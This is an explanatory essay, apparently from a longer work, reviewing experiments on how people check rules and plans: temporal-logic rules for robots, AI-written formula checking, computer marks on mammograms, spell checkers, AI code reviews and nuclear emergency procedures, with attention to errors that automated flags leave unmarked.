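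Suppose the author of the returns rule forgets to say what happens to an opened item without a receipt. In the flowchart, the second "Opened?" would have one arrow leading out instead of two. A manager who counts the arrows will notice the omission, but one who only follows them may miss it because each remaining arrow leads to a sensible action.

The manager can check the decision table more systematically by counting combinations. Three yes-or-no conditions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A row with "either" in one column covers two of them, so the five rows cover 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8. Without the last row the total would be 6, and the manager would know that some combinations were missing.

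If the author simplified the flowchart by removing the second "Opened?" and drawing an arrow straight from "no receipt" to "exchange", the shop would exchange opened goods for people who cannot show that they bought them. Neither check would catch this error. Every question would still have two exits, and the table's total would still be 8, because a single row would cover all four combinations without a receipt.

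Some evidence suggests that people leave things out when they draw flowcharts. In *Flowcharts versus program design languages: an experimental comparison* (1983), software designers who used flowcharts produced significantly worse designs, with less detail about the procedure, than designers who used a structured form of text. The flowchart users also abbreviated more and used other space-saving tricks. But the study found no consistent difference in comprehension when readers had equivalent, legible versions. The problem may therefore lie more in how people draw flowcharts than in how others read them.

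LabVIEW's boxes hide branches in another way, by showing one combination at a time. A reader has to click through to an empty branch to notice it. Even so, the students in Whitley's experiment found errors better with LabVIEW diagrams than with text. None of these results separates missing branches from other errors. An experiment could do so by deleting the same branch from a flowchart and a matching text, then comparing how many readers of each notice.

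## Checking a robot's rules as formulas, English or decision trees

Some robots plan their own movements within rules that people have approved in advance. Reviewers of these rules have to consider every plan the rules allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules for robots playing capture the flag, presented as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and asked them whether the rules guaranteed a win. This task is closer to plan review than most of the flowchart experiments, which tested whether people could follow a procedure that was already correct.

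Siu and colleagues doubted the common claim that people can easily understand rules written in formal logic. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

### Rules about time

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must happen over time. This experiment used a version called signal temporal logic (STL), which attaches a range of times to each condition. G means a condition must hold throughout that range, and F means it must hold at least once during the range.

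Suppose a robot starts at home on this grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right.

```
[    ]  [    ]  [flag]
[    ]  [red ]  [    ]
[home]  [    ]  [    ]
```

To win, the robot must reach the flag and then return home by step 10, without ever entering the square of the red player, who does not move. Someone proposes this rule, in which ∧ means "and":

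```
G[0,10](not red) ∧ F[0,10](flag) ∧ F[0,10](home)
```

In indented English:

```
All of these must be true:
    at every step from 0 to 10, the robot is off the red square
    at some step from 0 to 10, the robot is on the flag
    at some step from 0 to 10, the robot is at home
```

As a decision tree:

```
Off the red square at every step from 0 to 10? --no--> FORBIDDEN
   |
  yes
   v
On the flag at some step from 0 to 10? --no--> FORBIDDEN
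   |
  yes
   v
At home at some step from 0 to 10? --no--> FORBIDDEN
   |
  yes
   v
ALLOWED
```

A reviewer can quickly find a plan that obeys this rule and wins. The robot goes up twice and right twice, reaches the flag at step 4, and returns home by the same route at step 8. But the robot would lose if it walked to the flag and stayed there. That plan also obeys the rule, because the robot was at home at step 0, before it moved.

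The author can repair the rule by changing the times to F[0,5](flag) and F[6,10](home). The robot then must be at home after reaching the flag, and every plan that obeys the rule wins.

Participants in the experiment chose among three answers. A set of rules was valid if every plan that satisfied it won. It was invalid if some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or if no plan could satisfy it. For example, the rule above would be impossible to satisfy if it required reaching the flag by step 3, since the flag is four moves away. One losing plan that satisfies the rules proves them invalid, but one winning plan isn't enough to prove them valid.

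### Less accurate than approving everything

Siu and colleagues recruited members of the public and used email to recruit researchers in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. Each correct answer increased their pay.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

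The format had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the length or nesting of the rules. Participants tended to prefer the text version, though the differences in their ratings were small. They disagreed most about the decision tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest.

Whether the rules were valid mattered much more. People were more often right than wrong about valid rules (d = 0.82), but more often wrong than right about rules that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants therefore did worst on the rules that would do the most harm if a reviewer approved them.

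People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but with or without that knowledge, participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The 13 who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to help anyone judge whether an answer was correct (d = 0.12).

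### Why people approve bad rules

Siu and colleagues call the tendency to judge rules valid an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, though the tendency also looks like a response bias towards approval. Reviewers who stop there have checked whether the robot can win, when the task was to check whether it must win. Telling them to be stricter might not help much unless it also made them look for a losing plan.

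Siu and colleagues looked for the same tendency in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed students and researchers with some training in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is similar to STL but has no numerical time ranges. In the relevant questions, people saw a formula and one sequence of events, such as lights turning on and off, and said whether the sequence satisfied the formula. This is easier than judging all possible sequences, and people did better than in capture the flag. They still had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula. In one round of the survey, apparently the last, which had only 11 students, right answers to these questions did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

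A specific misunderstanding may explain much of this pattern. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but many people thought red could stay on forever. Anyone who believes this will accept some sequences they should reject. The mistake accounted for 29 of the 64 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in a round with 57 students, and for 9 of the 14 in the last round. The reanalysis is therefore weaker evidence than the capture-the-flag results that people are generally inclined to approve.

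### What the lack of a format effect can support

Siu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each format, and their experiment could have missed a modest difference. If each format made up a third of the 1,860 judgments, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points in accuracy between two of them. The experiment would probably have detected a gap of 15 points.

A format also cannot help much if people lack the skill the task requires. Most participants were new to formal logic, and some counted everyday arithmetic as experience with it. Even the experts were probably new to checking rules by hand. Better-trained reviewers might benefit from a format that did not help these participants. But unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem, since the text version had none. Siu also told MIT News (2023) that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter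 in any real system".

All the formats also stated the rules without showing a route. A reader of the decision tree above can easily check a given route by answering three questions, but has to think of the losing route first. Larkin and Simon would call thinking of that route inference, the part of the work they thought depended least on the display. A timeline might help a little more. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses software that draws a timeline from a formula to help non-experts inspect it. For the robot, the timeline could show that the periods for reaching the flag and being at home overlap completely, which might lead a reviewer to wonder which comes first.

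Siu and colleagues suggested having reviewers compare several sets of rules and choose the valid one, because a yes-or-no question can bias them toward answering yes. They also suggested showing reviewers example runs beside the rules and training them to look for violations, as auditors do.

### Making reviewers draw routes

A year later, Siu and other colleagues tested a more active way of using examples. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 people judged ten sets of rules for a similar game, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from red players. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

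One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw routes on the map that obeyed the rules. They had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, the program rejected any route that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
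| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although drawing took nearly twice as long. Each group had only about 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing with feedback could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. Confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

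The routes people drew help explain why drawing had so little effect. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules. People whose routes obeyed the rules were more likely to answer correctly when the rules were valid, but less likely to when the rules were invalid. They could draw three winning routes, conclude that the rules were safe, and miss the losing route. Others may have reached the right answer for a bad reason, by drawing a losing route that the rules forbade.

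One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If even such a robot could not lose, the rules were valid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases might help, but they did not test this.

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur, since people were not significantly more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. The procedure may have offset the bias, because two of the three groups had to draw three routes to approve the rules but only one to reject them. The smaller sample and the change from three answers to two also make it hard to compare the studies.

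### Letting software choose the examples

Greenman and colleagues' students got 47% of their formulas wrong when translating from English into LTL, so people may want an AI system to write the rules instead. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK for checking AI-written rules, which they describe in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK starts with several candidate rules, typically about four, and looks for concrete cases where they give different results. The user accepts or rejects each case, and PICK drops any candidate that conflicts with two of these judgments.

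Given the faulty and repaired versions of the robot's rule as candidates, PICK could show a robot that walks to the flag and stays there, which the faulty rule allows and the repaired one forbids. The reviewer would only have to see from the map that the robot never comes home.

Prasad and colleagues tested this with regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns in text, such as a valid time of day. They recruited 150 people with programming experience, 50 for each of three versions of the task. The table shows how many people reached the right result.

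| Pattern | Chose from a list of formulas | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of the letters a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (every formula was wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging examples helped significantly with the words and the dates. It helped significantly with times of day only when the list was hidden, and it made no significant difference with variable names. Seeing the formulas while judging examples made no significant difference on any of the four problems.

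People who chose from a list were already comparing several formulas, as Siu and colleagues had proposed, and they still did badly on two of the four problems. For the dates, 32 of the 50 picked a wrong formula and only 13 said none was right. This suggests that comparing rules is not enough by itself and that the examples were what helped. The result for dates may overstate PICK's benefit, though, because a person who judged the examples inconsistently could eliminate every formula by accident and be marked correct. For the words, one formula was correct, so careless elimination would have lowered people's scores.

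Prasad and colleagues also report that novices using PICK did as well as people trained in LTL. They took the figures for trained people from earlier studies, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one for regular expressions.

PICK chose cases that separated one candidate from another, while Hurley's participants had to invent their own and often drew routes from which they learned little. This may be why examples helped in the PICK experiment but not clearly in Hurley's, though the tasks also differed. PICK's method depends on having candidates that differ where the error is. If all four versions of the robot's rule let it stay at the flag, the method would not favor showing that route, and a reviewer might again see only robots that win.

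## Computer marks on mammograms and the cancers they leave unmarked

Like PICK, a program that flags possible errors can leave some of them hidden. A flag is a mark, highlight or warning that points a reviewer to a possible problem. The reviewer still has to find the problems that the program doesn't detect, and the flags may make that harder.

Much of the evidence comes from mammography. Searching an image differs from reading a plan, but a radiologist using computer marks and a reviewer using flags both make the final decision about material that a program has only partly checked.

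### What a blank area tells the reader

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks areas that might show cancer. The reader, usually a radiologist or a trained radiographer, decides whether a marked area is dangerous and is supposed to search the unmarked areas as usual. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied a program called R2 ImageChecker. It marked around 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation, but it placed an average of two marks per case, most of them false alarms.

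Suppose a similar program puts at least one mark on 90% of the cases with cancer and 70% of those without, and 1% of women have cancer. Among 10,000 women, the results would be:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 90 | 6,930 | 1.3% |
| No marks | 10 | 2,970 | 0.3% |

A mark raises the probability of cancer only from 1% to 1.3%, while a case without marks is a third as likely as average to show cancer. Alberdi and colleagues also note that the absence of marks may be more informative than their presence. A reader can therefore reasonably find an unmarked image reassuring. But ten women with cancer have unmarked images, and only the reader can find their cancers. A reader who searches unmarked images less carefully will miss more of these cancers.

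CAD can also mark the wrong part of an image that does contain a cancer. The reader may then examine the marked area, find it harmless, and overlook the cancer elsewhere.

### Films that the computer had failed to mark

In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the CAD tool R2 ImageChecker. On average, CAD made no significant difference to how many women with cancer they recalled for further tests or how many healthy women they cleared. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis by Alberdi's team found that CAD had helped some decisions and harmed others, depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

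CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how its failures affected people. So Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, CAD had marked the cancer correctly in 10, only other areas in 11, and nothing in 9. They kept the set as similar as they could to the trial's sets so that readers would not notice how often CAD was failing.

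Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with CAD and recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see, so they had 19 other readers judge the same cases without CAD. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
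| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD recalled significantly fewer of the cancers that CAD had missed than readers without it, whether it had marked the wrong area or nothing at all. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where they were, and their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Without those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

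For the cases without marks, the percentages in the table imply a d′ of about 0.75 with CAD and 1.07 without it, and a c of about 1.18 with CAD and 0.64 without it. (These values are rough because they come from averages over many readers.) Readers with CAD were thus much more reluctant to recall a woman whose images were unmarked, which also spared some healthy women further tests. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly. Others may have noticed something suspicious but dismissed it because CAD had not marked it, although the program was designed to help people find abnormalities, not to diagnose them.

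The main weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers without CAD also did better on the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped, though this difference was not significant. These readers may have been more willing to recall women, which would explain part of the gap on the other cancers. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the difference was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and nine for correctly marked ones.

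The readers had also learned to trust CAD that missed about 30% of cancers, but in the experiment it missed two-thirds. Four of the ten who answered a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when CAD fails, but not how many cancers hospitals miss as a result. Later experiments found the same pattern. According to *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of CAD advice affects people, correct marks reduce misses, but people miss more cancers when CAD fails than when they have no CAD.

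The size of a mark may also matter. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to recall healthy women when the marks were larger. But mark size was not randomized, so the larger marks may have surrounded areas that already looked more suspicious.

### A Swedish trial that found more cancers

The best evidence for computer support comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without Transpara, a newer AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

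Besides marking images, the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report on the trial. The score was used for triage, determining how many radiologists would read the images. It also gave the radiologists the system's rating of how suspicious the whole examination was, which makes it a kind of flag.

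| Part of the AI support | Examinations | Function |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist reads the images | Scores 1 to 9 | Triage |
| Two radiologists read the images | Score 10 | Triage |
| Radiologists see the risk score | All | Flag for the whole examination |
| "Extra high risk" label, with instructions to recall unless the finding is obviously false | Top 1% | Flag for the whole examination |
| Marks on suspicious areas | Scores 8 to 10 | Flag for a place in the image |

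The trial compared the whole package with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination without AI, so we cannot tell from it how much the marks contributed. The marks appeared later than in many CAD systems. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the software hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the images themselves. The risk scores, however, were visible from the start.

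Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to bias the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce recalls of healthy women and high scores to reduce missed cancers. Alberdi's readers seem to have adjusted their thresholds in much the same way, but with a program that was often wrong about the cases they saw. The Swedish radiologists did not always follow the system, since they recalled only 39% of the women labeled "extra high risk".

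The trial is less informative about cancers that the AI did not mark. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, which carried no marks. We can't tell whether they would have found more without AI, because the researchers did not run the system on the other group's images. The AI-supported group had fewer detected invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40). Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI might give these cancers low scores, but earlier research did not support this, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

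The higher detection rate also does not mean that many fewer cancers went undetected. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The detection rate compares these with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found later or, in some cases, never have caused harm. The AI clearly helped radiologists find more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings, but it remains uncertain whether it reduced the number of missed cancers that soon caused trouble.

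### How the total can rise while unflagged detection falls

Suppose a program checks building schedules like the one with the crane. It flags every double booking but cannot detect a missing inspection. Reviewers receive 100 faulty schedules, of which 80 have a double booking and 20 lack an inspection.

| Errors found | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Double bookings (80) | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
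| Missing inspections (20) | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| All errors (100) | 58 (58%) | 77 (77%) |

The flags raise the total from 58 to 77, even though reviewers find only half as many missing inspections as before. A study that reported only the total would not show this harm.

Let s be the share of errors that the program flags, g the gain in detection for flagged errors and l the loss for unflagged ones. The total rises when

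s × g > (1 − s) × l

Here g is 30 percentage points and l is 25, so the flags increase the total if they cover more than about 45% of the errors. Alberdi's results look so much worse than those of the British trial partly because CAD correctly marked only a third of the cancers in Alberdi's set, but about 70% of those in the trial.

Flags can help reviewers catch more errors in total and still do more harm than good if the unflagged errors are more serious. In the example, reviewers catch 24 more double bookings but five fewer missing inspections, so the flags make things worse overall if a missing inspection is more than about five times as harmful as a double booking, as it might be for a crane.

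The program is especially likely to leave omissions unflagged because a missing step leaves no words to highlight. It could warn separately that the schedule lacks an inspection, but only if it has a rule that requires one.

### Arrows on a battlefield and wavy lines in a letter

A correct flag can also distract people from something more important nearby. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. In a virtual-reality room, 16 people searched a hilly landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards soldiers. The researchers occasionally placed a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier, and reporting the device took priority over everything else.

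People found the mines much faster when an arrow pointed to them, and no less accurately. But they noticed the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near a soldier and 53% of the time when it was near a tank marked by an arrow (p = 0.002). The arrows always pointed to a real target, so incorrect arrows cannot explain the difference.

The gap may have arisen because each search ended when the person reported something. The arrow led people quickly to the tank, so they had less time to come across the device. A reviewer who stops after dealing with the last flag in a plan could miss an error in the same way. But tanks and soldiers also look different, so the arrow may not account for the whole gap.

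Spelling and grammar checkers are closer to plan review, because people use them to find errors in text. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported on a test in which Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, had 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter in Microsoft Word. Only half of them saw Word's red and green wavy lines.

| Verbal test scores | Average errors without the checker | Average errors with the checker |
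|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

With the checker, students who were good with words did almost as badly as the others. Each of the four groups had only about eight students, but the full experiment, which added 32 graduate students, found a similar loss of advantage. In the letter, the checker underlined five errors, missed five others (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and underlined five correct passages by mistake. It helped students fix the errors it underlined. But when they used it, students of both ability levels spoiled more correct passages, and the better ones left about twice as many of the missed errors in place.

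The checker was wrong about two-thirds of these 15 passages, so the letter was a severe test, like Alberdi's set of mammograms. In an ordinary letter with mostly simple typing errors, the checker might well have reduced the total number of errors. The loss among the better students is still a concern for plan review, because companies often rely on their most skilled people to catch what software misses.

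### Machine-written reviews of code

Software developers now receive many of their flags from AI systems that comment on code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) analysed 54,713 such comments from 341 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Unlike a wavy line, a comment explains what might be wrong, but it too draws attention to particular places.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted problem.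 The researchers wrote this review but told the developers that it came from a machine.

| | No machine review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
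| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, yet developers who started from them found no more than developers who started from nothing. If they kept all of those 42%, they found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed, whereas developers without a machine review found about half of all the problems. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians and because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder. Still, it fits the pattern in mammography of help on flagged errors and a loss on the others, and here the two effects cancelled out.

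The extra problems in the ChatGPT condition were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted problems the most serious on average and ChatGPT's additional ones the least serious. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and developers did not become more cautious about the parts that ChatGPT had not mentioned.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far in concluding from this experiment that machine reviews are counterproductive because they push people to look only at the places mentioned. A typical developer with a ChatGPT review commented on about as many lines as one without, and found as many planted problems. The difference was that developers who started from the same machine review tended to comment on the same lines. This overlap would matter most to a team that relies on several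 reviewers to catch what the others miss, as in software inspections.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably find more of the planted problems. The third condition suggests what would happen if a tool found them all: developers kept almost all of the comments they were given and still added, on average, between five and six problems they had found themselves. They saved no time, because they had to read the comments and check them against the code.

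Existing comments can also help people notice errors. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and others, in which 85 people reviewed code with or without earlier reviewers' comments. The comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Highlighting doubtful text

A program can highlight the parts of an AI-written answer that are most likely to be wrong, and a reviewer could then check those parts first. This seems more honest than flagging them as errors, but it raises the same question of whether reviewers will miss errors in the unmarked text.

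*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked everything not highlighted. One common way to measure uncertainty is to have a model answer the same question several times and see where the answers differ. If the model repeats a false claim each time, the claim gets a low uncertainty score and no highlight. The unmarked errors are therefore the ones the model states most consistently, which readers may find especially convincing. This argument is based on how such systems work rather than on evidence of what users do.

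*SHAM-Bench* (2026) measured how much an automatic detector missed by comparing its output with 10,066 passages that people had labelled as false or unsupported. The detector marked 74.9% of them at least in part. A second AI model sorted the 2,524 missed passages and attributed 64% to mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, and the passages the detector marked were real errors, it found about 89% of the real errors. A reader would still have to find the remaining 11% without a highlight. Highlights that covered only part of an error were 31 words too short on average, which is enough to leave a whole false sentence looking safe.

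In an experiment for *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some answers had highlights, and students checked these faster. The highlights marked the facts that an answer relied on, not the passages most likely to be wrong, so the result does not show whether highlighting likely errors works. A reader could use such highlights to compare an answer with its source, as the office manager could compare "lunch for ten" with the original request. *HoT* cites earlier research by Ramírez and others in which good highlights saved people time and poor ones made them less accurate.

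None of these three works tested whether people miss more errors in text a program leaves unhighlighted. A suitable experiment would plant errors inside and outside the highlights and include a group that sees the same text with no highlights.

### Looking first and learning what the tool misses

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before seeing the machine's review. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this order with mammograms. Some participants saw CAD marks from the start. Others searched without marks, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the marks. The second group missed fewer cancers overall and did not raise more false alarms than the first.

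This contradicts the fear, which the paper attributes to Du-Crow and others, that people will search carelessly if they know the marks are coming. But when CAD was right, people missed 11% of the cancers if they searched first and 6% if they saw the marks immediately. Perhaps some were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Searching first is therefore most useful when the program misses many errors, and it could make results slightly worse when the program misses almost none.

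Telling readers to examine the films before the CAD output may not be enough. Alberdi's readers had that instruction, but they had the marks beside them on a sheet of paper. The Swedish software hid the marks until a radiologist turned them on, which makes it harder to look at them too early. A program that checks plans could likewise hide its flags until the reviewer has written down a first judgment.

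Another remedy is to tell people that the program makes mistakes. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that this helped people find cancers. Experiencing the mistakes firsthand may have a similar effect. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), people noticed unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. Reviewers could get this experience by practising on examples that include the program's failures, rather than by using a worse program.

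A warning should cover the kind of mistake readers need to catch. The organisers of the British trial showed readers examples of inappropriate marks during training, which taught them about false alarms but not about missed cancers. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, researchers told radiologists a CAD system's false alarm rate and asked them to estimate the probability of cancer. The radiologists took the rate into account when the CAD result was positive, but not when it was negative.

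That is close to correct, because the false alarm rate has little effect on the probability of cancer after a negative result. Suppose 1% of women have cancer and CAD detects 90% of the cases. If its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the probability of cancer after a positive result falls from about 15% to 4%, but the probability after a negative result rises only from 0.11% to 0.13%. The probability after a negative result depends much more on the share of cancers CAD misses. If that share rises from 10% to 30% while the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the probability triples to about 0.32%.

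Reviewers may still need something more specific than the overall miss rate of a program that checks plans. The program in the building example could miss only 20% of all errors and yet miss every forgotten inspection. Reviewers would know which errors they have to look for themselves if the program had a label such as "checks for double bookings, does not check for missing steps."

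## Emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms

When something goes wrong and a reactor shuts down, the operators follow written instructions step by step. Experts wrote and approved these procedures in advance, so the operators' main job is to follow them correctly. But just as the designers of an error-flagging program cannot provide for every kind of error, these experts cannot foresee every accident. Occasionally a step is wrong for the situation, and somebody has to notice the error.

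A crew that reads a step correctly and realises that it would do harm is doing something like finding an error in a plan. An experiment on procedure formats may measure only slips in following the procedure, where a crew misreads a step and does the wrong thing.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the system under pressure, so the operators concluded that there was too much water. They reduced the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

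Procedures at the time were mostly event-based. Operators had to work out what had happened, such as a broken pipe, and then open the procedure for that event. If they misdiagnosed the event, they followed the wrong procedure. Symptom-based procedures, which replaced them, start from what the instruments show. Operators who see that the core has too little cooling, for example, act to restore it even if they don't yet know the cause. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the symptom-based procedures for one type of reactor cover even sequences of events that engineers consider very unlikely.

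Emergency procedures still involve diagnosis. Plants with Westinghouse reactors have separate procedures for a leak and for a ruptured tube, which operators reach through a series of checks. Operators also use small decision trees to monitor the most important safety functions, and these trees direct them to another procedure if one of those functions is in danger.

The move from events to symptoms changed the content of the procedures, and *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989) explains that their format changed too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had studied the text procedures at Three Mile Island and concluded that they failed mainly because they offered no systematic way to diagnose a problem. Guidance for the NRC in 1981 added that procedures should cover less severe but more likely emergencies, which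 earlier ones had neglected. Many plants chose flowcharts when they rewrote their procedures, although neither criticism required them.

At plants with General Electric reactors, the new instructions required operators to carry out several procedures at once. With text in notebooks, operators had to keep their place on several pages, so designers printed the procedures side by side on one large sheet, with lines connecting the steps. Because the instructions and the layout changed together, if operators did better afterward, the improvement alone would not show which change had helped.

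### One step in three forms

Barnes and colleagues discuss a step for restarting the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. Operators should do this only if pumps are available and the water is far enough below its boiling point. Suppose the limit is 15 °C. Many plants use two columns, with the expected response on the left and what to do otherwise on the right:

| Expected response | Response not obtained |
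|---|---|
| 7. Water at least 15 °C below boiling AND a pump available in each loop | Go to step 9 |
| 8. Start one pump in each loop | Try the other pump in that loop |

As a flowchart:

```
Water at least 15 °C below boiling? --no--> Go to step 9
   |
  yes
   v
Pump available in each loop? --no--> Go to step 9
   |
  yes
   v
Start one pump in each loop
```

And as a computerised display that fetches data from the plant:

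```
Step 7  Water at least 15 °C below boiling   now 22 °C        MET
        Pump available in each loop          A: yes  B: yes   MET

Step 8  Start one pump in each loop          [ ] done
```

The three versions leave the operator with different work:

| | Two columns | Flowchart | Computerised display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | The first answer while checking the second | The current place on the chart | Very little |
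| Find | The readings, and the correct column | The readings, and the correct arrow | Nothing, unless the operator wants to check a reading |
| Verify | Both conditions together | One condition at a time | That the fetched readings are true and suit the purpose of the step |

In the flowchart, an operator reaches the question about pumps only after answering yes to the question about the water, so the operator doesn't need to remember that answer. Barnes and colleagues expect this to reduce errors in procedures with many decisions. They recommend text for a plain list of actions, because boxes and arrows would take up space without making the list clearer.

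They also see two disadvantages in splitting a step this way. First, a flowchart fixes the order of the questions. If the water is too hot when the operator reaches the first box but cools a minute later, the operator has already followed the arrow to step 9 and will not start the pumps. Text that joins the conditions with "and" implies a less rigid order. Second, a flowchart can hide the reason for an action. A new operator who has just confirmed that pumps are available might think this is the only reason to start them. An operator who doesn't know why a step is there is less able to question it.

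A format that helps people follow a procedure could make it harder for them to notice that the procedure is unsuitable. But Barnes and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning about examples and did not test it on operators.

### Official guidance and its evidence

The NRC published its main guidelines for writing emergency procedures, NUREG-0899, in 1982. They dealt with text, and much of their advice concerned wording. For instance, a condition should come before the action that depends on it, as in "IF the reactor trips, THEN trip the turbine". *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981), an earlier report for the NRC, based its recommendations on established principles of presentation and a review of typical faults in existing procedures.

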